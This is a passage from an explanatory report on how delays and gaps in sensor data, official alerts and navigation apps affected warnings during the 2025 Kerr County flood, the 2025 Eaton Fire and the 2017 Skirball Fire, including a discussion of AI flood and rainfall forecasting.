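| Radar | Rain over a wide area, indirectly | Usually several minutes | True amounts in extreme rain |
| Rain gauge | Rain at one spot | Minutes to over an hour | Heavier rain nearby |
| River gauge, hourly reports | Water level at one spot | 72 minutes in the Kansas City example | Everything upstream |
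| River gauge, Kerr County | Water level at one spot | 22 minutes | Everything upstream |
| Street sensor | Water depth on one street | Often a few minutes | Streets without a sensor |

### Kerr County, July 4, 2025

In the Texas Hill Country, thin soil over limestone sheds rain quickly into narrow rivers. The North and South Forks of the Guadalupe River meet at Hunt, and the river flows east from there through Kerrville, Center Point and Comfort. Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp, is on the South Fork about five miles upstream of Hunt, and that stretch of the fork had no river gauge. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flood killed 119 people in Kerr County, 27 of them at the camp.

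The Inspector General reconstructed the night from alerts, call logs and gauge data. At 1:18 p.m. on July 3, the local Weather Service office issued a flood watch, meaning flooding was possible. At 1:14 a.m. on July 4, it issued a flash flood warning based on radar, which reached phones around Hunt as a Wireless Emergency Alert. The river there was still at 7.69 feet, almost the same as at 10 p.m., according to Fox 4's *A deadly pattern*. It reached its flood stage of 10 feet at about 3 a.m.

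Rainfall data showed the danger earlier. At 2:28 a.m., forecasters wrote in a chat channel for emergency managers and the media that rainfall was about twice the amount expected to cause a flash flood and that flooding had "likely begun," according to The Kerr County Lead's *The monster in the canyon* (2026). Some Kerr County officials had no account on that channel.

The office issued a river flood warning for Hunt at 3:19 a.m. and one for Kerrville at 3:33 a.m. River flood warnings do not trigger phone alerts. Between 3:38 and 3:43 a.m., forecasters called the county's emergency management coordinator twice and got no answer. They also called the sheriff's office three times, hoping to check the radar against "ground truth," the term used in the log, but each call disconnected immediately. Two dispatchers handled more than 400 emergency calls over several hours that night, according to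 Bose and colleagues.

At 4:03 a.m., the office declared a flash flood emergency, its most urgent alert, which reached phones in the area. The Kerr County Lead reported that people had already died upstream of Hunt by then. According to the Inspector General's account, the forecasters stopped waiting for the county's confirmation and acted on radar and rain gauge data, which was fresh but imprecise. The account doesn't show whether the office would have declared the emergency sooner if a call had been answered.

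Forecasters reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 a.m. Staff confirmed flooding at low-water crossings, where roads dip through creek beds, but were too busy to talk for long. The coordinator answered at 6:19 a.m., after the flood had reached Kerrville.

The county also had a phone notification service, CodeRED. At 4:22 a.m., a firefighter asked dispatchers to use it to tell Hunt residents to find higher ground, according to KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025). The dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve the message. The sheriff later told lawmakers that the message went out at 5:01 a.m., but KSAT found no record of any CodeRED alert before 5:34 a.m. The delay was 39 minutes by the sheriff's account and at least 72 by the records KSAT saw. Even in 39 minutes, the river at Hunt rose about nine feet, judging by its average rate between 4:05 and 5:10 a.m. Better sensors would not have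 shortened this delay, because the firefighter could already see water over the highway.

### How much rise the data age hid

The recorded rise at Hunt, from 10 feet at about 3:00 a.m. to 37.52 feet at 5:10 a.m., averages about 0.21 feet a minute. When the newest reading was 22 minutes old, the river was on average

22 × 0.21 ≈ 4.7 feet

higher than the forecaster's screen showed. A bridge deck four feet above the last reported level could already have been under water. If the gauge had sent data only once an hour, as in the Kansas City example, a reading could have been 72 minutes old and about 15 feet too low.

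The river rose faster than average at times. Bose and colleagues report a rise of 2 feet in 5 minutes at Hunt, or 0.4 feet a minute. At that rate, a 22-minute-old reading is 8.8 feet too low. Over 72 minutes, the river would rise 28.8 feet, which is more than the whole recorded rise, so it can't have risen that fast for that long. The gauge's record from 4:05 to 5:10 a.m. is a better check on the hourly case. The river rose 15.5 feet in those 65 minutes.

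Downstream at Comfort, the river rose 26 feet in 45 minutes, or about 0.58 feet a minute. At that rate, a reading 22 minutes old would have been almost 13 feet too low, and the whole rise could have occurred between two hourly reports. Similar figures sometimes appear for Hunt. The Kerr County Lead reports that a state senator cited a rise of about 29 feet in 45 minutes near Hunt, but the gauge there recorded no rise that fast before it stopped.

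As with the speed of a fire front, a safety decision has to use the fastest plausible rise rather than the average. At Hunt, the average would have given a correction of 4.7 feet, but the river could have risen 8.8 feet.

### The last reading and the silent gauge

The river at Hunt almost certainly crested above the reported 37.52 feet. Bose and colleagues found that the gauge failed at 5:10 a.m., while the river was still rising almost steadily, and Pantell's table lists the gauge as damaged, with no recorded peak. The Inspector General describes 37.52 feet as both the crest and the gauge's last recorded level. Morris (2025), in the Weather Service's *July 2025 Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report*, also gives that figure as the crest but lists the gauge as destroyed.

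On the day of the flood, USGS (2025) listed the Hunt gauge as not reporting and said that crews could not reach it. USGS later estimated the peak flow by surveying high-water marks, the lines of mud and debris that a flood leaves behind.

After the readings stop, a program that keeps showing the last value will draw a flat line at 37.52 feet, as if the river had stopped rising. If the program replaces missing values with zero, the river will appear to have drained. A program that raises an alarm only when a new reading crosses a threshold will not raise one, because no new readings will arrive. The program should mark the current level as unknown and show that the river was last measured at 37.52 feet and rising.

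With a latency of seven minutes, the 5:10 a.m. reading would have arrived at about 5:17, and the next was due by about 5:32. A monitoring program could have flagged the gauge as overdue at that point. By then, the river could have been near 43 feet if it had kept rising at the previous hour's average rate. With hourly reports like those from Kansas City, the program might have had to wait until 6:22 a.m. before treating the missing reading as a fault.

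Silence can also be evidence of a severe flood, because floods destroy gauges. In a hypothetical example, a forecaster puts the chance of an extreme flood at 1 percent. In any given hour, an extreme flood silences the gauge 20 percent of the time, and ordinary faults silence it 0.1 percent of the time. If the gauge goes silent, the chance of an extreme flood becomes

(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.67.

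The missing report raises the probability of an extreme flood from 1 percent to 67 percent. The exact figure depends on the assumed failure rates, but the probability rises as long as gauges are more likely to fail during an extreme flood than at other times.

Backup sensors help only if the same flood is unlikely to destroy them too. At Hunt, the rain gauge and the river gauge belonged to the same station, and both went offline in the storm. Pantell also lists the river gauge near Center Point as damaged. Radar kept working because it measures the storm from a distance.

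### Lead times of 106 and 26 minutes

The Weather Service aims for a lead time of at least 65 minutes on flash flood warnings. Hunt had 106 minutes, from the first warning at 1:14 a.m. until the river reached flood stage at about 3 a.m. Kerrville, 9.5 miles downstream, had 26 minutes. Forecasters issued its first flash flood warning at 5:34 a.m., when they declared a second emergency based on the wave that the Hunt gauge had recorded. The river reached flood stage at Kerrville at about 6 a.m.

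Kerrville had more time to prepare than Hunt but got a shorter warning. The flood began rising at Hunt at 2:45 a.m. and reached Kerrville at 5:15 a.m., according to Pantell, so the Hunt gauge could in principle have given Kerrville more than two hours' notice. Forecasters warned of moderate flooding at Kerrville at 3:33 a.m., almost two and a half hours before flood stage, and raised the forecast to major flooding at 4:46 a.m. But these were river flood warnings, which the system wasn't set up to send to phones. For Kerrville, the rules for delivering warnings caused more delay than the age of the river data.

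The 26-minute figure also depends on when the flood is said to have started. Morris puts flood stage at Kerrville at 5:45 a.m., which would make the lead time 11 minutes. *Summary of the Central Texas floods in early July 2025* (Moore, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) dates the start of the steep rise to 5:15 a.m., 19 minutes before the alert. The river then rose about 32 feet in an hour and a half.

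The figure for Hunt is limited in a different way, because it measures the time until the river reached flood stage at the gauge, which is a poor guide to conditions upstream at Camp Mystic. The 1:14 a.m. warning also didn't indicate how bad the flood would be. It was the ninth for that stretch of river since 2020, and the first eight had passed without mass casualties, according to The Kerr County Lead. People who had seen those warnings had some reason to expect this one to pass the same way.

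NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, objected to judging single warnings against the 65-minute goal, which it said was an average for all flash flood warnings. The local office averaged 99 minutes across 43 flash floods from July 2 to 6. The Inspector General replied that an average hides differences between communities. NOAA's average is a reasonable measure of an office's performance over a season, but a system that decides whether a particular road or campsite is safe needs the figure for that place.

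### What AI forecasting adds

In Kerr County, heavy rain began at about 1 a.m. and the river at Hunt reached flood stage two hours later. A warning based only on rain that had already fallen could have given Hunt about two hours at most, and the actual warning gave 106 minutes. More time would have required a forecast of where the rain would fall, and such forecasts are where AI could help most in flash floods.

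Forecasters had already identified the general danger. At 7:10 p.m. on July 3, the Weather Service's national rainfall center warned of storms over the Hill Country that could produce more than three inches an hour. Public forecasts called for one to three inches across several counties, with isolated amounts of five to seven. They did not identify where the heaviest rain would fall. The South Fork drains about 97 square miles, and a storm 15 km to one side would have sent much of its water down another valley.

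AI rainfall models learn from past radar and satellite images how rain areas move, grow and fade. They run quickly enough to make a new forecast from each new set of observations. *An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal et al., 2025) describes Google's Global MetNet, which predicts rain for the next 12 hours in 15-minute steps, on a grid with cells about 5 km wide. It produces a forecast in under a minute and, in tests against radar and satellite measurements, was more accurate than standard hourly forecasts at all the rainfall rates and lead times examined. Because it works from satellite data, it can cover countries with few radars. In January 2026, NVIDIA released StormScope, which predicts storms over the United States up to six hours ahead and, according to the company, outperforms physics-based models at short-range rainfall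 prediction.

A common score for such models is the critical success index, which divides correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. If a model correctly predicts heavy rain in six places, misses it in four and wrongly predicts it in four, its score is 6/14, or 0.43. An average score over many storms doesn't show how well the model would place one rare, nearly stationary storm over one small valley. For flood warnings, a more useful test would score the model's rainfall forecast for each river basin and count how many minutes earlier the model would have justified a warning.

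Other AI models forecast river floods. Nearing, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, trained a neural network on records from 5,680 gauges. The network uses weather data and each basin's features, such as size, slope and soil, so it can apply what it learned from rivers with gauges to those without. Its five-day forecasts of extreme floods were about as reliable as the leading global system's same-day estimates. That is a large gain for slow floods on big rivers, but the model worked in one-day steps, which are too long to track a rise like the one recorded on the Guadalupe at Hunt, which took 130 minutes.

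Few streets have sensors, so Google had little data for training a model to forecast flash floods in cities. Its researchers used the language model Gemini to extract about 2.6 million flood events from news reports, creating a dataset called Groundsource. In March 2026, Google began publishing urban flash flood forecasts built with this dataset, up to 24 hours ahead. Each forecast covers an area roughly 20 km across, which is precise enough for a city to put pump crews on standby but too coarse to show which underpass a driver should avoid. Relying on news reports also makes accuracy hard to measure, because a correct forecast counts as a false alarm if a street floods at night and no newspaper mentions it.

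In August 2026, replying to reviewers of *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves*, Bose argued that a detailed model of this flood couldn't be validated because the Hunt gauge had failed before the peak and the South Fork had no gauge. An AI model trained on the surviving records lacks the same data, and similar gaps are likely wherever extreme floods destroy the instruments that measure them.

### The second flood, July 2026

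Kerr County flooded again on Thursday, July 16, 2026. The Boerne Star's *Guadalupe River higher than last July storm* (2026) reports that the river peaked at 37.08 feet at Comfort, above the 35.64 feet that the Weather Service recorded there in 2025. The peak at Hunt was lower, at 20.5 feet.

By then, the Upper Guadalupe River Authority had launched RiverHub, a website with radar and rain gauge data, and the county had installed flood sirens. But two weeks before the flood, the plan for activating the sirens was still a "work in progress" (Grunau and Satija, 2026, *Kerr County has new flood sirens*). Residents were also asking who would be responsible for the new warning system (Morgan, 2026, *One year after Hill Country floods, UGRA and Kerr County roll out*).

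Some of the response came earlier in the night than in 2025. Amestoy reports in *How Thursday unfolded* that Kerrville opened its emergency operations center at around 2 a.m. and that the Weather Service declared a flash flood emergency for Hunt, Ingram and Kerrville at about 3 a.m. In 2025, the first flash flood emergency came at 4:03 a.m., and Kerrville's came at 5:34. The two storms developed differently, so the clock times alone don't prove that the system had improved.

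The warning was late again downstream. The emergency warning for the river below Center Point came at about 5 a.m., after the river had risen 32 feet in four hours at the gauge there. The county's first confirmed death was in Center Point.

Paul Welch, who has a riverside cabin near Comfort, checked radar and rain gauges on RiverHub before going to bed at midnight, and what he saw reassured him. Four hours later, a neighbor phoned to tell him to get out (Mallonee, 2026, *What another Texas flood revealed about the state's warning system*). The river at Center Point, four miles upstream, had risen 25 feet while he slept.

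The website may have been accurate at midnight, but by 4 a.m. Welch's information was four hours old. More frequent updates would not have helped him, because he was asleep. In both years, a call from the same neighbor woke him. He needed an alarm that could wake him, such as the phone notifications USGS sends when a river passes a height the user has chosen.

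## Evacuation orders and official alerts in fast fires

In Los Angeles County, a wildfire evacuation order usually starts when a firefighter or deputy sees fire and reports it by radio. At a command post, the incident commander's team decides whether the fire now threatens more people and, if so, which evacuation zones to clear. Planners drew the zones in advance, using large streets and natural landmarks as boundaries where they could. A representative of the county's Office of Emergency Management at the command post passes the list of zones to the county's emergency operations center, where staff prepare the message in Genasys software and send it.

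Some of these steps were still manual in January 2025, according to the consulting firm Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026), which covers one night of orders. The representative's phone messages from that night include a picture of a list of zones on a paper pad.

Another consulting firm, McChrystal Group, had already studied the whole process. The county published the first version of the firm's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) in September 2025. The consultants found that issuing an alert took 20 to 30 minutes. They also called the process slow and convoluted because it involved leaders in several departments, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The county had signed an expanded contract with Genasys only in November 2024, and four staff members were trained in the new software when the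 fires began.

The operations center sends an evacuation order as a Wireless Emergency Alert to phones in the chosen zones and as a change to the zones' status on a digital map that other software can read. Genasys handles the map and the phone alerts in separate programs. *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations* (Nicchitta, 2025), a progress report by the county's acting chief executive, states that in December 2025 the county had not yet enabled automatic updates from the map program to the alert program. The map and the phones could therefore show different information for a time.

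### Delays that a timestamp hides

Official alerts commonly travel between computers in a standard format called the Common Alerting Protocol. Each message includes when it was sent, but the format has no field for when someone observed the hazard.

At 3:25 a.m. on January 8, 2025, the county ordered people to leave the western part of Altadena, a community in the foothills north of Pasadena. The order was a response to radio traffic from 2:18 a.m. An app that fetched the order at 3:26 and calculated its age from the timestamp would have reported one minute, although the observation behind the order was 68 minutes old. The app could not have detected the other 67 minutes, because that delay occurred within the agencies before the county issued the order.

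A zone with no order can mislead software even more. At about 1:00 a.m., sheriff's deputies began evacuating homes in west Altadena, while the official feed still listed no order or warning there. A navigation app or driverless car that relied on the feed alone would have treated those streets as normal for almost two and a half more hours. As with a list of closed roads, software should treat a missing entry as unknown, especially next to a zone that already has an order.

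### The night of the Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on January 7, in a canyon east of Altadena. The first evacuation zones extended only as far west as Lake Avenue, a long north-south street that divides the community. The timeline below combines Citygate's account with McChrystal's, which Los Angeles County has published as a separate document.

| Time | Event | Time before or after the order | Source |
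|---|---|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | High winds ground firefighting aircraft | 8 h 40 min before | Los Angeles County |
| Before 10:30 p.m. | Fire moves slowly west along the foothills | About 5 h before | Citygate Associates |
| 10:50 p.m. | First 911 reports of fire west of Lake Avenue | 4 h 35 min before | Los Angeles County |
| 11:49 p.m. | A fire chief reports a burning building west of Lake Avenue | 3 h 36 min before | Citygate Associates |
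| 12:55 a.m. | First burning building there that damage inspections later confirmed | 2 h 30 min before | Los Angeles County |
| 2:18 a.m. | Command hears that the fire is moving west and starts choosing zones | 67 min before | Citygate Associates |
| 2:33 a.m. | A police officer reports a whole block burning west of Lake Avenue | 52 min before | Citygate Associates |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The zones reach the emergency operations center | 25 min before | Citygate Associates |
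| 3:25 a.m. | The county orders west Altadena to evacuate | – | Citygate Associates |
| 5:13 a.m. | Satellite data place the main front one block west of Lake Avenue | 1 h 48 min after | Citygate Associates |

Grounding the aircraft left command without an aerial view of the mountains. One helicopter crew was still reporting at 6:54 p.m., nine minutes after the official grounding, and described the fire pushing strongly east. The crew returned to base at 7:18. When command acted on the westward spread at 2:18 a.m., its last aerial view was about seven hours old.

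That old view matched what commanders expected. A 1993 fire in the same mountains had also pushed east first, and this time homes in the east were burning by 8:40 p.m. Meanwhile, the western side of the fire crossed the middle slopes, out of sight of the streets below. At 12:56 a.m., the operations chief, who directed the crews, stopped about a mile east of Lake Avenue, where smoke cut visibility to 50–75 yards. The most intense part of the front was on a ridge 1,200 feet above.

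Fire-spread software would not have filled the gap. Citygate Associates points out that these models must be corrected with regular observations of the real fire, and that they work for fires in vegetation but not in neighborhoods full of buildings. The state's observation plane, which gathers data for a larger model, couldn't fly either.

The agencies were nevertheless receiving information about west Altadena. Between 11:49 p.m. and 12:55 a.m., people reported three separate fires west of Lake Avenue. Between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m., crews were dealing with about 30 burning buildings across the area, roughly one new address every two minutes. The operations chief had to assign a crew to each address and had little time to notice that the addresses were spreading west. Around midnight, a security supervisor from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory warned command of catastrophic consequences if certain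 buildings there caught fire, and commanders spent about two hours dealing with that warning.

A program could have plotted these addresses and flagged the first cluster west of Lake Avenue, but it would have had to deal with unreliable reports. According to Los Angeles County, none of the locations in the 911 calls that began at 10:50 p.m. appears in the later damage inspections. A program that raised an alarm at the first call would have acted on one of these reports. Waiting for the third fire would have delayed the alarm until 12:55 a.m., still 83 minutes before command acted.

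Commanders' information about their own evacuation orders was out of date too. At 11:30 p.m., the operations chief texted the incident commander to ask him to add two zones in Sierra Madre, a city east of the fire's origin. The commander replied that they were in the queue, but the county had already ordered both to evacuate at 11:08 p.m.

The public also relied on outdated information. "The fire is moving east" became a popular phrase on social media. It was fairly accurate early in the evening, but people kept repeating it after the fire changed direction. McChrystal's account links the phrase to reluctance to leave among residents west of Lake Avenue.

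### The 67 minutes between decision and alert

Command took about 42 minutes to get a list of zones to the operations center, from 2:18 to about 3:00 a.m. Staff there took another 25 minutes to send the orders, which is within McChrystal's range of 20 to 30 minutes. A reviewer who measured only the sending step would have found a normal delay and missed the longer delay before it.

The list covered 12 zones in Altadena and one around the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, plus six zones in neighboring La Cañada Flintridge that were to receive warnings to prepare to leave rather than orders to go. Neither account explains why choosing these zones took most of the 42 minutes. Commanders may have been debating how many people to move, waiting for a clearer report, or handling other emergencies. Each cause would need a different remedy, and the published times don't show which was responsible.

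The fire kept moving while the list was being prepared. At 2:33 a.m., a police officer reported a whole block burning west of Lake Avenue, and at 2:43 deputies reported significant fire on both sides of the avenue. The warnings for La Cañada Flintridge went out at 3:36, 11 minutes after the orders for Altadena.

A fire front moving at 3 km an hour, the speed in the earlier canyon example, covers 1.25 km in 25 minutes and 3.35 km in 67 minutes. It crosses half a mile (0.8 km) in 16 minutes, so if officials started on an alert only when the front was that close to a zone, the fire would arrive before they had finished even the 25-minute sending step.

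The main front in Altadena moved more slowly than that once it reached the streets. FireGuard, a National Guard program that maps fires from satellite and drone images, placed it two blocks east of Lake Avenue at 3:53 a.m. and one block west at 5:13. But embers traveled ahead of it, and Citygate's map for 2:00 a.m. shows them probably landing up to a mile away, so a zone half a mile from the front could already have been at risk.

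### Alerts sent to sleeping people

An alert sent at 3:25 a.m. reaches many people's phones while they are asleep, as disaster researcher Tricia Wachtendorf noted about the fires in an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2025). Research shows that people have to hear an alert, understand it, believe it, see that it applies to them and confirm it before they react. These steps add to R, the time needed to decide and act, even after the official feed has sent the alert.

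Alerts were also harder to receive that night. Damage and safety shutoffs cut power in some areas, and the county's progress report lists gaps in phone and data coverage in canyons, remote areas and places affected by shutoffs. According to McChrystal's account, older residents were among those who weren't monitoring alerts. People who couldn't receive alerts or weren't monitoring them needed a siren, a neighbor or a deputy at the door to warn them.

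The same week, phones across Southern California received an evacuation warning meant for people near a fire in Woodland Hills. FOX 11's *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure* attributes the error to a software failure that has since been corrected. A false alert can make people doubt the next one, so a faster system also has to send its alerts to the right people.

### Investigators with different questions

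By December 2026, four organizations had examined the alerts. McChrystal did its review for the county's supervisors. California's governor commissioned the Fire Safety Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, which built a timeline from radio recordings, dispatch records, images and other evidence, according to its *Southern California Fires Timeline Report Released* (2025). Citygate cites this timeline for the slow westward movement before 10:30 p.m.

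The institute's second report, in October 2026, ran to 723 pages and drew on interviews with nearly 300 people from 22 agencies. Becker (2026), in *No single failure explains the devastation of the LA fires, report finds*, notes that some agencies supplied incomplete information and that some records were sparse. Another news account of the report, *State Investigation Affirms Failures of LA City, County Response* (2026), emphasized failures to plan, communicate and respond. The two headlines are compatible because many failures can contribute to a disaster without any single one explaining it.

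Citygate's review was narrower. At the county fire department's request, the county's lawyers retained the firm in January 2026 to investigate a reported three-hour delay in evacuation orders for west Altadena. *Los Angeles Fires*, the California State Auditor's outline of its audit, includes the question of whether authorities notified residents in time. The auditors published their results on December 1, 2026.

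| Investigator | Main question about alerts | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| McChrystal Group | How well did the county's alert process work? | Outdated policies and inconsistent practices weakened it |
| Fire Safety Research Institute | What happened, and which weaknesses did it expose? | Many weaknesses, with no single failure behind the losses |
| Citygate Associates | Did command hold back orders, given what it knew? | No |
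| California State Auditor | Did residents receive timely alerts? | In some zones, late or not at all |

*Audit Finds Delayed Alerts in Palisades, Eaton Fires* (2026) reports that auditors compared each alert with the fire's position. In the Eaton Fire, one zone never received a Wireless Emergency Alert for its evacuation order, and nine groups of zones received theirs only when the fire was within half a mile or had already arrived. In the Palisades Fire, which started the same day, three zones received no such alert, and five received one only when the fire was within half a mile.

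Citygate judged commanders by the information they had, while the auditors measured when the alerts reached people. Both conclusions can be correct, because commanders who can't see a fire may act as soon as they learn of it and still be too late.

They also differ on when the danger arrived. Citygate emphasizes the main front, and by that measure the 3:25 a.m. order gave west Altadena 1 hour and 48 minutes of lead time. The order was two and a half hours late if measured from the first confirmed burning building, and more than three and a half hours late if measured from the fire chief's report at 11:49 p.m.

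Citygate Associates argue that many of the fires before midnight probably started when wind brought down power lines or pushed trees into them. If so, those fires gave little indication of where the main front was heading, which supports Citygate's view of what commanders could have known. The cause matters less to nearby residents, because in extreme wind a burning house can ignite the next one whether an ember or a power line started the fire. The time of the first dangerous fire is the better measure for routing a car or warning a resident.

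Citygate's strongest claim is that commanders would not reasonably have ordered the evacuation sooner. This is a judgment about how much weight to give the scattered reports, and the records alone can't settle it. Citygate's independence is also limited because the fire department under review initiated the work. Los Angeles County's *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports* notes that California's attorney general has opened a separate investigation into the county's response.

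### What the deaths can show about the alerts

All 19 people who died in the Eaton Fire were in the nine groups of zones that the auditors identified as receiving late alerts. All but one of them died west of Lake Avenue, according to LAist. Seven people died in the Palisades zones with late or missing alerts. The auditors said they had not established that the delays caused or contributed to any deaths.

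The overlap in the Eaton figures needs the same caution, because late alerts and deaths could occur together even if the alerts made no difference. A fire that advances quickly and out of sight delays alerts and also makes escape harder. The nine groups may also have contained most of the people in the fire's path. Most of the 31 people who died in the two fires were over 50 or had potential disabilities, so some may have needed help leaving more than they needed an earlier alert.

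Earlier alerts might well have saved lives, but the count of deaths by zone doesn't show how many. To estimate that, investigators would need to know whether each person who died received a message, when they noticed it, whether they tried to leave and what stopped them. They would need the same information about neighbors who survived.

### A correction 16 months later

The record of the night changed after the public had drawn conclusions from it. In September 2025, McChrystal reported that fire staff in Altadena recalled suggesting shortly before midnight that command evacuate the foothills as far west as La Cañada Flintridge, but command staff did not recall the suggestion. PBS SoCal described an hours-long delay between the suggestion and the alerts.

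Citygate then found the text messages sent minutes after the call, and they named only the two Sierra Madre zones. In May 2026, 16 months after the fire, McChrystal Group rewrote the paragraph to include the messages and to say that they do not confirm the earlier account. It did not change its findings or recommendations.

The messages weaken but don't disprove the claim that command ignored a warning about west Altadena. The call lasted six minutes, and a text about two zones doesn't record everything said on it. Citygate reasons that the operations chief would have followed up on an unanswered request, as he did for Sierra Madre. This is plausible, but it is an inference. The two consultants also disagree on when the call began, giving 11:23 and 11:24 p.m.

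Revisions to disaster records also affect AI systems built from them. A model trained on the 2025 version would have learned that a request to evacuate west Altadena came more than three hours before the order. Developers should therefore record which version of an event their training set uses and when investigators last revised it.

### Changes since the fires

The county has worked mainly on giving commanders newer information. FireGuard produced images every 15 to 45 minutes during the Eaton Fire, but commanders had no access to them that night. By December 2025, the fire department had added FireGuard and the evacuation zones to Tablet Command, the software its officers use to manage incidents. It was also testing an OroraTech service that combines data from more than 25 satellites and uses AI to find hot spots.

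The Los Angeles County Fire Department's *County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026) describes the OroraTech service as a way to track fires, including those started by embers, when aircraft can't fly. The statement gives no results from the test. OroraTech's pixels may be too large to distinguish a new house fire from a larger one nearby.

FireGuard's images from the Eaton Fire allow a rough estimate of how much sooner evacuation orders could have gone out. The image from 1:07 a.m. showed the most intense fire on a ridge, heading toward the canyon above northern Altadena. If it had reached command 10 minutes later and command had acted on it at once, the same 67 minutes of processing would have put the orders out at 2:24 a.m., about an hour sooner.

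If command had chosen zones in 10 minutes instead of 42, the orders would have gone out at 2:53 a.m., even without new images. With both the image and the faster decision, they would have gone out at 1:52 a.m., still 57 minutes after the first confirmed building fire. The estimate for the image is optimistic because it assumes that a busy commander would have recognized the threat immediately.

McChrystal recommended removing unnecessary handoffs and letting the representative at the command post change a zone's status directly. In its December 2025 progress report, the county said it was still drafting the evacuation plan that would define these roles. It was also training staff for a round-the-clock watch center, due by February 2026, to replace a single on-call officer who had a cellphone. Nicchitta reports that dispatch software can now show when a 911 caller is in an evacuation zone,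 so the dispatcher can tell the caller to leave. Dispatchers can relay an order this way only after officials have issued it.

The sheriff's department has also begun equipping about 280 patrol vehicles with a two-tone evacuation siren. The siren could wake people who miss a phone alert, if deputies can reach their streets.

None of the published accounts includes a before-and-after measurement of the time from observation to alert. The county has drafted a worksheet that would make one possible. On it, the representative would record when command requested an action, when the zone's status changed and when the alert request reached the operations center. Adding the times of the original field report and of the alert's arrival on phones would cover the whole process. The county could then test changes in drills and see which step they shortened.

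Another of McChrystal's recommendations does not require faster data. Whenever officials order one zone to evacuate, they would have to issue at least a warning or a shelter-in-place order for every adjacent zone. The county had no such policy in January 2025. At 9:00 p.m. on the night of the Eaton Fire, it ordered two zones immediately east of Lake Avenue to evacuate. Under the proposed rule, the zones across the avenue would have received a warning at about the same time, nearly four hours before the first confirmed building fire there. Some residents might have ignored a warning that lasted for hours with no visible fire, but most residents would still have been awake when it arrived.

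## Driver reports and traffic data in navigation apps

Navigation apps use data from their users' phones as well as official orders like the one that reached west Altadena late. The phone data can reveal a problem before any agency announces it, but only while people are still on the road.

### How an app estimates road conditions

A navigation app divides the road network into short segments and estimates how long each takes to drive. A routing algorithm then searches for the route with the lowest total time. Google also considers a road's surface, size and directness. Waze, which Google owns, strongly favors shorter trips and gives less weight to staying on main roads, according to LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017).

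Most of the speed data comes from phones, which send their positions automatically. According to Google's *Data foundation*, speed estimates for roads with few live signals rely more heavily on historical data. The app may therefore show a normal speed for a road that nobody has driven in the past hour.

Drivers also report crashes, floods and other hazards by hand. Closure reports face stricter rules because closures divert traffic. Waze's *Report road closures* explains that a driver's report changes that driver's route immediately, but the closure appears on the map only after more drivers report it. Transport agencies and volunteer map editors can enter closures directly.

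| Waze input | What has to happen first | Wait before it affects other drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Phone speeds | Phones move along the road | Seconds to a few minutes |
| Hazard report | One driver reports it | Little or none for a warning on the map |
| Driver's closure report | Several drivers report it | Until enough reports arrive |
| Closure from an agency feed or map editor | Someone enters it | 1 to 4 minutes after entry |
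| Closure sent by email | Staff process it | Up to two business days |
| Crisis event | An editor submits it and Waze staff review it | Until the review is finished |

Waze measures the one to four minutes from when someone enters the closure. In Los Angeles in 2017, information from officers in the field went through several checks before the city's transportation department sent it to Waze. As with evacuation orders, the timestamp on the closure didn't account for the time those checks took.

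### The Skirball Fire

On December 6, 2017, the Skirball Fire shut Interstate 405 at the Sepulveda Pass in Los Angeles. Officials evacuated more than 700 homes, according to Mashable (2017), and commuters used their phones to look for other routes.

*Waze sent commuters toward California wildfires, drivers say* (2017) describes how a USA Today reporter asked Waze at midmorning for a route to the Getty Center, a museum. Instead of the usual freeway route, the app suggested the back streets of Bel-Air, including Bellagio Road, which led to the heart of the fire. A police officer was standing at the intersection to stop drivers, but the app showed neither the roadblock nor the fire.

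Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017) reported that officials at roadblocks had to turn back other drivers whom navigation apps had sent there. One Twitter user complained of being unable to mark the freeway as closed in Waze because the app accepted closures only from people nearby. That rule prevents prank reports, but it also blocks reports from people who have heard about a closure and stayed away.

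During the 2017 California wildfires, the Los Angeles Times reported that police were asking drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were steering them onto open streets in burning neighborhoods. The department later softened its advice, and Officer Mike Lopez said drivers could use the apps, but "with caution anywhere near the fires," according to CBS News' *Navigation apps could pose risk in California wildfires* (2017).

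Waze replied that the police were working from Wednesday morning's information. Its spokesperson said that staff had worked that afternoon to update the map. By Thursday, the app listed 16 shelters and about 110 closed road segments around the region's fires. The police warning may have been out of date when many people read it, but the reply doesn't show that the map was right on Wednesday morning, when the reporter used it. On Thursday, Waze's directions to the museum still didn't mention a fire.

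Waze also said such neighborhoods would normally appear as off limits within an hour or two. A fire front moving at 3 km an hour, the speed used in earlier examples, covers 3 to 6 km in that time.

By Friday afternoon, Waze had marked about 443 road segments as closed, according to Inverse's *California Fires* (2017). The total may have risen since Thursday because the fires spread or because Thursday's list was incomplete. Neither total shows how long each road had been closed before the closure appeared in the app. Waze said in a statement that the process had "worked as efficiently as it could," but it may still have been too slow for the fire.

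In a motion on December 8, city councilman Paul Koretz (2017) wrote that the apps had recommended streets in evacuation areas "because the data indicated there was no traffic." According to MyNewsLA, he told City News Service that the extra cars had also congested streets that officials were trying to clear for residents and fire engines, and that a simple code change could prevent this.

Changing the code would not have been enough, because an app can route drivers around an evacuation zone only if it has the zone's borders. LAist reported that nobody had sent those borders to the apps. In his motion, Koretz asked city departments to report on efforts to coordinate with the developers. The motion was still in committee when the Bel Air-Beverly Crest Neighborhood Council (2018) voted 22 to 0 to support it in June 2018.

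On Thursday, a web search for the fires brought up Google's Crisis Map, which used state data to show where they had spread, but directions in Google Maps didn't mention them. Faster data would not have helped people using Google Maps for directions unless Google also connected the fire map to the directions.

### Why an empty road looks safe

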